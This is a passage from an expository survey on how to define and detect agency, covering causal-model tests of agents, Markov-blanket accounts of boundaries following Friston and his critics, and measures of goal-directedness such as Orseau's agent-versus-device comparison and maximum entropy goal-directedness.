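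They didn't say in general when a coarser description is accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a condition. Roughly, a coarse causal model is valid if intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result always gives the same answer as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention. The paper proves that the one-agent model of the actor-critic learner meets this condition. The proof follows the arithmetic above. A best-responding critic's estimate for each action always equals that action's true expected reward, so an actor that picks the action with the higher estimate always picks the one with the higher expected reward.

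A different problem arises when two agents share the same utility. Kenton and colleagues consider a game in which a robot helps a human whose actions it can observe but whose preferences it can't. The first algorithm produces the right graph, but terminal arrows connect the shared utility to both decisions, so the second algorithm assigns them all to a single agent. The system violates the assumption that each connected group belongs to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat the merger as a mistake and hope that a future version can separate the two agents, perhaps by looking at what each knows when it decides.

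Jørgensen and colleagues show that merging is sometimes correct. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share the following payoff:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If each agent makes the best response to the other, they can get stuck at (0, 0), since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick (1, 1), so the one-agent model makes a false prediction and the systems count as two agents. But if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick 1 and the one-agent model is valid. Whether two systems with a shared goal are one agent therefore also depends on how they reason about each other.

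The same framework applies to larger groups. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. When payments gave citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, the one-agent model's prediction error was 95.0% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. Under median voting, it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen set each country's policy, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The model was bound to succeed in the first case, because each country's utility there is the exact sum of its citizens' utilities. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed that the model would work.

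The procedure can miss agents as well as merge them. Suppose one agent's action affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. The first might do the second a favour in the hope of getting one back. Kenton and colleagues note that their method classifies the first agent's decision as a chance event, because no object-level path leads from it to the first agent's utility. The decision affects that utility only through the second agent's policy.

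### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the choice of variables. They call this the relativism of variable types and illustrate it with a designer who draws a blueprint ($B$) for a thermometer ($T$), which may or may not give correct readings ($C$).

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
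| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness, a change in the temperature scale leads the designer to draw a different blueprint. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the same change leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out correctness instead, the goal becomes getting the right kind of thermometer.

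These results don't contradict one another, because $\tilde{T}$ means something different in the second model. It describes how people turn blueprints into thermometers when the blueprint is included, which doesn't depend on the scale, and which thermometers get made when the blueprint is left out, which does. All three descriptions of the same designer are reasonable.

The causal view has a good defence against the charge that agency is subjective. Whether a system is an agent depends on the frame, as velocity does, but not on anyone's opinion. Two experimenters who measure and change the same variables in the same way should draw the same graph. Much the same is true of causal claims in general, not only those about agents.

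The defence is limited because no rule selects the variables. Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should represent things we care about, have clear methods for measuring and changing them, take values that are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and be logically independent of each other. This excludes some bad models, but all three thermometer models seem to pass. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, accept in the post *Agency from a causal perspective* that agency therefore depends on the model. They imagine a Mr Jones who waters his lawn because he likes it green. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden.

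An observer must also decide which variables are mechanisms. Roman Leventov objects in a comment on the LessWrong post that the formalism gives no way to tell. He adds that the distinction between mechanisms and other variables seems to assume that policies change slowly, whereas people can reconsider a policy after a single event. That event would then be both part of one run and a cause of a new policy.

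The commenter who asked about the spinal reflex also worried that nobody can apply the definition to a physical system without some way to sort its variables into the two kinds. One author agreed that the method relies on such a division, but said that repetition supplies a natural one. An appendix to the paper describes a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its second choice depends on what happened in the first round. If the modeller leaves the first round out of the graph, the graph has a direct arrow from the mechanism for rewards to the mechanism for choices. Learning from particular events now appears as adaptation of a policy. This approach helps when the same situation recurs many times, but is less helpful when a person or a program faces a situation once. Even with repetition, somebody has to choose which rounds to leave out.

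In the same discussion, one author expected that a coarser set of variables might change how many agents there are, or which variables are decisions, but not whether there is any agency at all. The author had no results to support this, but Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved part of it. If none of the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse variable ever responds to anything, and the simplification preserves every distinction among that variable's inputs, then the coarse variable cannot be an agent either, except in a trivial sense. Any variable maximises a constant utility, so they require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two situations. The condition about inputs is just as important, as the case of language models shows.

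### Whether adapting to a prompt counts

A language model can change its behaviour a great deal in response to its prompt, and some later work counts this as adaptation. Otherwise, the model might seem to fail the test for the same reason as most trained policies in reinforcement learning, since it is a frozen policy in ordinary use. Miehling and colleagues, who base their definition of functional agency on this causal one, say that language models adapt "contextually", by using the conversation so far without changing their internal parameters. MacDermott and colleagues note that language models "can be taught some things in the prompt".

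Miehling and colleagues value contextual adaptation less than MacDermott and colleagues do. They rank it lowest of three kinds of adaptation, below a robotic gripper's ability to update its own parameters after a failed grasp and the human ability to rethink a whole strategy. MacDermott and colleagues use a scale from Dennett, on which creatures may adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They put language models on the highest level, learning from others, partly because of what people can teach them in a prompt.

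Whether the policy has changed also depends on the variables, and neither ranking settles it. Suppose a language model with frozen weights steers the mouse, and its prompt lists where the cheese was on the last twenty runs. Someone permanently moves the cheese from right to left. As the list fills with runs where the cheese was on the left, the model starts to steer the mouse left.

If the list is one of the variables, the model's policy is the rule that maps a list to a choice. This rule never changed, so there is no arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ and no agent. If we leave the list out, the policy changes from "go right" to "go left", so the arrow appears. The appendix uses the same step to turn learning from earlier rounds into a change of policy. Leaving out one variable is therefore enough to create an agent, which seems to be a counterexample to the hope that the presence of agency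 survives coarse-graining.

If we should include the list because a fuller model is better, then we should also include the state of a real mouse's memory as a variable. We could then describe the mouse as following a fixed rule from memories to choices, and it would stop being an agent too. Anyone who wants to count the mouse as an agent but not the language model needs some other difference between them.

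The paper's treatment of humans also favours counting the prompt. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because we usually adapt once we know that the consequences of our actions have changed, and that it is easy to tell us about such changes in words. An experimenter can also tell a language model about them in words. The paper's claim about frozen policies applies most clearly to policies that cannot find out that anything has changed.

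The difference in degree may still be large. A frozen model can use what it reads only in ways its training prepared it for, and it loses the information when the text leaves its prompt. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle, with separate interventions for short and long timescales. By these measures, the language model that steers the mouse would adapt within a few runs, but it would have to start again if someone deleted the list.

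## The view that a Markov blanket marks the agent's boundary

The causal experiment starts only after someone has chosen the variables, and that choice sets the boundary. Other researchers try to find the boundary from the data, by measuring which parts of a system carry information about which others. Their main tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the system's inside independent of its outside.

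Divide a system's variables into an inside $x$, a blanket $b$ and an outside $y$. Then $b$ is a Markov blanket if

$$p(x, y \mid b) = p(x \mid b)\,p(y \mid b).$$

In the barometer example, air pressure is a blanket between the needle and the storm. Real systems may satisfy the equation only roughly, and the usual measure of the shortfall is the conditional mutual information

$$I(x; y \mid b) = \sum_{x,b,y} p(x,b,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y \mid b)}{p(x \mid b)\,p(y \mid b)}.$$

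This is zero when the blanket is perfect, and it grows with how much the inside still reveals about the outside.

### From Pearl's networks to living things

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which use arrows much as causal models do and contain no loops. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and its co-parents (the other parents of its children). A program that estimates the variable can ignore the rest of the network, which saves a lot of computation when there are thousands of variables.

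Co-parents belong in the blanket even though no arrow joins them to the variable. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, shows why with an example. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make neurons in the spine fire, and the leg then kicks. Suppose the brain sends its command one time in ten, whatever the doctor does, and the neurons fire if either cause is present. If the neurons fired and the hammer didn't strike, the brain must have sent the command. If the hammer did strike, the probability of a command is only one in ten. So even someone who knows whether the neurons fired can learn more about the brain's command by checking whether the hammer struck.

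The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role as part of his *free energy principle*. A living thing lasts only while its temperature, blood sugar and so on stay within certain limits, so it has to avoid sensory states that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. The improbability of a sensory state $o$ is its surprisal, $-\ln p(o)$. Calculating this exactly means adding up over every hidden cause $h$ that could have produced $o$, which is rarely feasible, but there is a more tractable quantity that is never smaller:

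$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(h) - \ln p(h,o)] = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid o)\big).$$

This is the free energy, $F$. The term $q$ is a guess about the hidden causes, and the last term, which cannot be negative, is the distance between that guess and the best one available. A system can lower $F$ by improving its guess, which Friston identifies with perception, or by acting so that it receives less surprising input. He holds that anything that persists can be described as if it were lowering $F$.

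The description requires an inside that guesses about an outside, and the blanket separates the two. Friston divides the blanket into *sensory states*, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the outside. In vision, the state of the retina would be sensory and the state of the muscles that turn the eye would be active.

Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* tried to show blankets forming without anyone designing them. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that moved through a viscous fluid and affected one another only at short range. Once the soup had settled, he recorded which particles affected which electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. On a plot of the particles' positions, the blanket surrounded the eight like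 a cell membrane.

The strongest case for the view rests on results like these, in which the boundary appears to come from the system's own dynamics rather than from an observer's interests. In a 2019 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Ramstead and others wrote, "we are letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". The method also requires less than the causal one. Nobody has to say what counts as a goal, and in principle nobody has to intervene, because watching the system for long enough reveals the probabilities. If it worked, individuality, the first of the four conditions that Abel and colleagues set for agency, would no longer depend on an observer's choice. Some of Friston's collaborators think it would settle the other conditions as well. Kirchhoff and others wrote in 2018 that we can regard any system with a Markov blanket as an agent, if perhaps a rudimentary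 one, that optimises the evidence for its own existence.

### Many blankets in one system

A very simple system is enough to show the difficulty. Take seven variables in a row, numbered 0 to 6, each of which depends directly only on the one before it. Variables 2 and 4 form a blanket around 3, because

$$p(x_3 \mid x_0, x_1, x_2, x_4, x_5, x_6) = \frac{p(x_3 \mid x_2)\,p(x_4 \mid x_3)}{p(x_4 \mid x_2)},$$

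and the right-hand side mentions nothing beyond 2 and 4. By the same reasoning, variables 1 and 5 form a blanket around 2, 3 and 4, and separate them from 0 and 6. The row contains 28 unbroken stretches, counting single variables, and 24 of them have a blanket with something left over outside. In a row of 100 variables, the number is 5,046.

Requiring the smallest blanket doesn't help much, because somebody still has to choose the inside before the smallest blanket can be determined. Pearl calls a blanket with no unnecessary variables a *Markov boundary*. In the row of seven, {2, 4} is the Markov boundary of variable 3, and {1, 5} is the Markov boundary of the larger group. Friston chose the inside in his simulation by taking the eight most densely connected particles.

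The definition is also symmetric. Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the equation unchanged, so a blanket that screens off an organism from its surroundings also screens off the surroundings from the organism. A blanket could at most show where a boundary lies, and another criterion is needed to determine which side the agent is on.

Friston and his collaborators accept that there are many blankets, and describe them as nested. A cell has one, and so do the organ that contains it and the whole organism. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston give the examples of a cell's surface, an animal's sensory surfaces, and well-chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a province. A language model's prompt and reply could be another example. Having so many blankets may suit someone who believes that overlapping agents can all be real, but it is awkward for anyone who hoped that the statistics would single out one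 agent.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argued that the mind begins where the senses deliver their signals and ends, for the most part, in the spinal cord, where the nervous system sends out its predictions about movement. He treated everything beyond, including the rest of the body, as a hidden cause that the brain has to infer. Clark replies in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov blanket of a biological agent is "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". He thinks the boundary a theorist emphasises depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

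Clark cites an experiment in which researchers used Botox to stiffen people's faces and then asked them to read sentences, such as one about a close friend who has just gone into hospital. These readers took longer over emotional sentences. In a follow-up study, a gel that increased feedback from the face had the opposite effect. Clark concludes that understanding such sentences normally involves a loop that runs out through the face and back, and Hohwy's boundary cuts this loop in two.

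Hohwy could reply that the face still affects the brain only through the nerves that carry signals from it, so his blanket is still valid. That seems right, but a blanket around the whole body is also valid, and both rest on the same kind of conditional independence. A researcher studying how the brain estimates the position of the face has good reason to use Hohwy's blanket, but the whole-body blanket is more useful for explaining why Botox slows reading.

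### Whether the blanket is in the world or in the model

Bruineberg and colleagues have a more basic objection. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are properties of a statistical model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that much of the literature on the free energy principle conflates the two, so that a well-understood statistical tool seems to support claims about minds and organisms that it has nothing to do with.

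In the soup simulation, for instance, the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on each other. Friston left these forces out when he recorded which particles affected which, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this. He calculated the blanket from the resulting table of connections and then coloured the particles to match, treating a property of the table as a property of the particles.

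They use the knee-jerk reflex to show how far a blanket can depart from the border between an organism and its surroundings:

| Chosen inside | Parents | Children | Co-parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's command | The patient's intention | Spinal neurons | The hammer |
| The spinal neurons | The hammer, the brain's command | The leg's movement | Someone else kicking the leg |

In the first row, the doctor's hammer is part of the blanket around a process in the patient's brain. In the second row, the patient's brain and the doctor's hammer are both in the blanket as inputs to the spine, and nothing in the network shows that only the brain belongs to the patient.

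A modeller could make the network finer, since the hammer really hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Doing so moves the blanket to the newly added variables, and there is no obvious place to stop adding them. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a remark by Anderson that the last cause before the brain might turn out to be the chemicals at the nearest synapse. How fine the network should be depends partly on the available data. For example, data from a brain scanner that averages over many neurons can't support a model with a variable for each neuron.

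They conclude that users of blankets face a dilemma. If blankets are a property of models, they are useful and uncontroversial but don't show where agents end. Treating them as real borders might show this, but only with extra assumptions about what agents are, and the answer then depends on those assumptions. The 2019 paper illustrates the problem, since it also describes "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens", which suggests that researchers, not the organism, set the boundary.

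Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answers that Pearl and Friston blankets are one mathematical object in two settings, static inference and systems that change over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He adds that the free energy principle is physics rather than metaphysics and is compatible with *instrumentalism*, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. On this reading, researchers model an organism's boundary and improve their models by checking how well they account for the evidence.

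This is a sensible way to do science, but the view was attractive because the boundary came from the organism, independently of researchers' purposes. That is no longer true if the boundary is a useful fiction that researchers revise. The comparison with numbers also doesn't answer the main complaint, because Bruineberg and colleagues are mostly worried about what people infer from blankets, and two uses of the same mathematical object can support very different conclusions.

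Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find it useful to distinguish a blanket used as a modelling tool from one that marks a real boundary, but they think there is a continuum between the two. A modeller can start with a blanket as a mere tool and add detail, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane, until they are making specific claims about how a real boundary works. Seth and his colleagues also distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. A Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates an engine's speed, is a model of its surroundings only in the sense that an observer can describe it as one. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model, and researchers can support this claim by deriving new predictions from it and testing them.

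The proposal is reasonable, and the distinction between being a model and having one probably tracks something important about agency. However, one can draw a blanket around either the governor or the brain, so the difference between them lies in what happens inside the blanket.

### Whether living systems have blankets at all

Besides the problem of too many blankets, there may be too few of the kind that the original theory needs. Friston's early work assumed that if a system's inside and outside interact only through a physical boundary, such as a membrane, then the boundary's state is a Markov blanket.

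This does hold at thermodynamic equilibrium, when every change is as likely to run backwards as forwards. The probability of a state is then proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $E$ is the state's energy and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. If nothing connects the inside directly to the outside, the energy splits into two parts,

$$E(x,b,y) = E_{\text{int}}(x,b) + E_{\text{ext}}(b,y),$$

and so the probability splits into two factors, as the definition requires. But living things are not at equilibrium.

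A toy example shows what can go wrong. Let $b$ be a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step, and let $x$ and $y$ each copy the previous toss. Nothing links $x$ to $y$ except $b$. Yet they always match, and the current toss gives no information about the previous one. So

$$p(x=1, y=1 \mid b) = \tfrac12, \qquad p(x=1 \mid b)\,p(y=1 \mid b) = \tfrac14,$$

and $b$ is not a Markov blanket. The inside and the outside both carry traces of what the boundary did earlier, and its present state doesn't reveal those traces.

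In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) looked for the same failure in two standard models from physics. The first couples two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, through one variable in each. An earlier paper, co-written by Friston, had reported a blanket in this model after approximating its probabilities with a bell curve. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from ten million simulated runs. The conditional mutual information between the two sides was clearly above zero when the systems were coupled and close to zero when they weren't.

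The second was an Ising model with six elements, each in one of two states and influenced by the elements connected to it. With only six elements, Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the probabilities exactly. When the connections were symmetric, the system reached equilibrium and the blanket held exactly. They then drew 10,000 sets of asymmetric connections, and the blanket generally failed. The violations were larger in systems further from equilibrium, especially near the transition between order and disorder.

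Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that six variables is very few. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, cites a proof by Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a weakened, or "soft", blanket approaches 1 as systems grow. Soft blankets may leak, but the "blanket index" that measures the leak tends to zero in larger systems.

Even if the proof applies to organisms, it supports the blanket view less than Ramstead suggests. A result about the limit doesn't establish how large a system has to be before its blankets are good enough. If nearly every large system has blankets, then clouds and sand dunes do too, so having one is very weak evidence of agency.

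Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, use a different remedy, which is to condition on the blanket's whole history instead of its present state. Suppose that the system changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_x(x,b) + \eta_x, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = f_b(x,b,y) + \eta_b, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f_y(b,y) + \eta_y,$$

where the $\eta$ terms are independent noise. The outside doesn't appear in the equation for the inside, or the inside in the equation for the outside. Anyone who knows everything $b$ did can therefore treat it as an external force acting on two unrelated systems. In the coin example, someone with a record of all the tosses already knows both $x$ and $y$, so neither adds any information about the other. This restores the blanket and doesn't require equilibrium, though it does require a full record of the boundary.

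### Boundaries that move and leak

AI safety researchers have discussed another difficulty, which arises when the agent moves. Suppose a modeller represents a beetle on a chessboard with one variable for the contents of each square at each moment, and the beetle goes left or right depending on a smell. A blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, so the modeller has to fix the blanket's variables without knowing which way the beetle goes. If the inside includes both the left and right squares, it always includes one without the beetle, and if it includes only one of them, it sometimes misses the beetle. Almost anything we would call an agent moves in response to its surroundings, so this looks like a serious problem for blankets in general.

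The usual answer is that a blanket can also consist of quantities calculated from the model's original variables, such as the temperature of the beetle's shell, wherever the shell is. The critic who raised the problem accepted this and narrowed the claim to blankets that fit neatly into a causal model.

This answer has two problems. We use the direction of the arrows in a causal model to tell a boundary's inputs from its outputs, but quantities calculated from many variables at once may not fit into such a model. It also isn't clear how anyone would come up with "the temperature of the beetle's shell" from a list of squares without already having some idea of what a beetle is.

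Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, keeps the direction of influence and drops the demand for perfect independence. He divides the state of the world into four parts: the *viscera* $V$ of a living system, its *active boundary* $A$, its *passive boundary* $P$ and the environment $E$. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive one. Two quantities measure how well the division works. With a prime for the next moment in time, they are

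$$\text{infiltration} = I(V', A';\, E \mid V, A, P), \qquad \text{exfiltration} = I(P', E';\, V \mid A, P, E),$$

averaged or otherwise combined over time. Infiltration is information that reaches the inside without passing through the passive boundary, and exfiltration is information that gets out without passing through the active boundary. If both are zero, perception and action are cleanly separated. Critch expects real boundaries only to come close, and calls them approximate directed Markov blankets.

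Leakage alone wouldn't identify a living system, since a stone sealed in a perfectly insulated box leaks nothing. So Critch also requires the boundary and viscera to jointly implement a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going. He measures this by how well a *decision rule* predicts what the system does. The rule takes the state of the viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera state and action. Because it takes account of the environment only through the boundary, it can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. Unlike Friston, Critch thinks organisms survive by preserving their ability to make decisions, and he doubts that they minimise surprise.

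Critch writes about living systems and avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic. His most useful change for the question of agency is to make boundaries a matter of degree, so that we can compare two proposed boundaries for the same system by how much they leak. But someone has to propose the boundaries first, and he gives no threshold for how much leakage is too much. Garrabrant likes the proposal but doubts, in the comments, that every part of a boundary is naturally active or passive, since some parts may be controlled by both sides or neither. He would also prefer to treat boundaries as features of the world rather than as sets of physical nodes.

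### Searching for a boundary by computer

Beck and Ramstead try to automate the search. They concede that a blanket shows only that a system *can* be divided in a certain way. Every element has a blanket at every moment, and allowing blankets to move adds even more. Earlier researchers reduced the number by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements throughout. That rules out flames and living things, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, but still admits any arbitrary segment of a fuse. Beck and Ramstead drop this requirement and instead look for the division that has the right blanket structure and gives the simplest adequate account of the whole system.

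The algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time. It labels each element at each moment as inside, boundary or outside, and summarises all elements with the same label in a few broad variables. To enforce the blanket, it lets the inside and outside summaries affect each other only through the boundary summary, and an element can't switch from inside to outside without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the summaries and the summaries from the labels, adjusting the equations as it goes. Solutions score higher for fitting the data and lower for complexity. Different runs can reach different solutions, so Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and reported the solution with the best score.

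They tested it on four simulated systems. The burning fuse is the clearest success. The algorithm labelled the flame as an object, with a boundary at its front and back, and followed it down the fuse until it went out. This shows that Markov blankets can apply to things whose matter is always changing, whereas Friston had written in 2013 that a candle flame could not have one. Even here, some runs picked out the burnt section behind the flame as the object, though these solutions scored lower.

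The algorithm produced two common answers for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. In the more frequent one, the object is whichever balls are swinging, the outside is the balls at rest, and the boundary exists only for the instant of a collision. In the other, the resting balls are the boundary, the swinging balls on one side are the object, and those on the other side are the outside. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in both ways, as a single pendulum or as two groups that interact. Reproducing both views is a strength of the algorithm, but it means the result doesn't establish which division is correct.

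The third system was a single Lorenz system, in which one point circles in one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labelled the point as the object in one region and as the outside in the other, with the boundary in between. This is a sensible description of a change of phase, but "object" here means a period in the point's history, and the labels "object" and "outside" could be swapped.

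The last was a simulated soup of particles that forms a cell-like body with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five. After the membrane developed rotating, whip-like strands, the algorithm gave it a new label, so the same membrane counted as two objects at different times.

The algorithm does choose between boundaries, but only after its users have decided what to measure, how many objects to allow and how detailed each summary can be. In the cell simulation, Beck and Ramstead restricted the summaries to make the algorithm more likely to find compact objects. The version they tested also assumes that the summaries change linearly, and they warn that it can't be relied on for prediction. Better versions may remove some of these limits, but every version must start from a particular set of measurements.

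Beck and Ramstead consider a label good if it makes observations less surprising, and they do not claim that the labelled objects have any metaphysical significance. Calling a cluster of smaller particles a proton is useful because it lets us predict how the cluster will interact with other things without tracking what goes on inside it. The same reasoning justifies labelling a flame or a planet, so the standard identifies things in general, and deciding which of them are agents would take a further test.

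## The view that agency is a gain in prediction from assuming a goal

One such test is whether assuming that a thing has a goal helps us predict what it will do. Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*. We suppose that the thing has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On Dennett's view, the thing is an agent to the extent that this predicts its behavior. In the *physical stance*, we instead predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of nature.

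*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is a strong case for the intentional stance. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than the huge list of weights needed to describe it mechanically. By this standard a frozen network can be an agent, although it would generally fail the causal test because it doesn't adapt.

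### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into rival sets of hypotheses. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for achieving it. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, averaged by their prior weights, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device hypotheses. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

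$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Suppose an object can move only left or right, there is a ball on the right, and the object moves right ten times in a row. The hypothesis that it wants the ball gives each move a probability of 0.9, so the probability of all ten is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. If the only alternative is a device that moves at random, the probability under the device hypothesis is $M_d = 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, and the object is almost certainly an agent. But if the observer gives half the device prior to the rule "always move right", which predicts the behaviour perfectly, $M_d$ rises to about 0.5, and the object is probably a device.

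| Device hypotheses | Agent hypotheses | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | Wants the ball on the right | 0.997 |
| Moves at random, or always moves right | Wants the ball on the right | 0.41 |
| Moves at random, or always moves right | Wants the ball on the right, or one on the left | 0.26 |

The object's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The last row splits the agent prior equally between two goals, one of which predicts that behaviour very badly.

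Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under their device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and the kind of square directly ahead. Each agent hypothesis assumes that the triangle is trying to reach a particular balloon and may make mistakes at an unknown rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each set of hypotheses assigned to the triangle's path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

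| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |

These verdicts are mostly sensible. The direct route to a balloon makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device, and even the very roundabout route counts as an agent's. The last row is more troubling, because its agent score comes from a version of the method that lets goals change along the way. With fixed goals, the agent score is 92.1 and the device scores much better. So an observer's assumption about whether agents can change goals can reverse the verdict, even when nobody disputes the system's boundary or what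 it did.

One way to avoid choosing hypotheses by hand is to use Ray Solomonoff's well-known proposal, which considers every possible computer program and gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. But some of these programs compute the best action for a given goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of such a program. The agent description can therefore be favoured only by a fixed margin, however long the observer watches. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit but creates the opposite problem. The penalty doesn't count the planning in the agent hypotheses, so nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description, but they give no independent reason for this factor.

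They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. This is faithful to Dennett's view. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict a mouse from its physics and would gain very little by assuming that it likes cheese.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. They start from a causal model, pick out some variables as the system's decisions, and propose a utility function $U$ that the decisions might serve. Because a system can pursue $U$ imperfectly, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. These policies form a set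 $\Pi_U$. Each describes a system that pursues $U$ with a certain competence and has no other systematic tendencies.

The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy $\pi$ is the predictive accuracy of the best member of this set, minus that of a uniform guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

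The sum runs over the decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information on which each decision can depend, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

For example, consider a mouse that can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The set $\Pi_U$ contains the policies that go towards the cheese with probability

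$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures competence. Setting $\beta = \log 2$ gives 0.8 and the best predictions, so

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log\tfrac12 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that finds it 80% of the time, because assuming that it minimizes the same utility function predicts its behavior equally well.

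Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The maximum score is higher when the system has more decisions to make or more options to choose from. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random.

MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with chance, so a system counts as goal-directed more easily under MEG than under the comparison with devices. A device that can only move right, in a world where the ball is always on the right, gets the maximum score for ten moves, $10 \log 2 \approx 6.9$. If the ball is on the left as often as on the right, the score falls to zero. Someone using MEG therefore has to choose test situations in which a simple habit and a goal would lead to different behaviour.

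When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. They can also specify only a set of *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and consider every utility function over them. In larger problems, they use a neural network to search for the best utility function. The search may miss that function, so the score it finds is a lower bound on the highest score.

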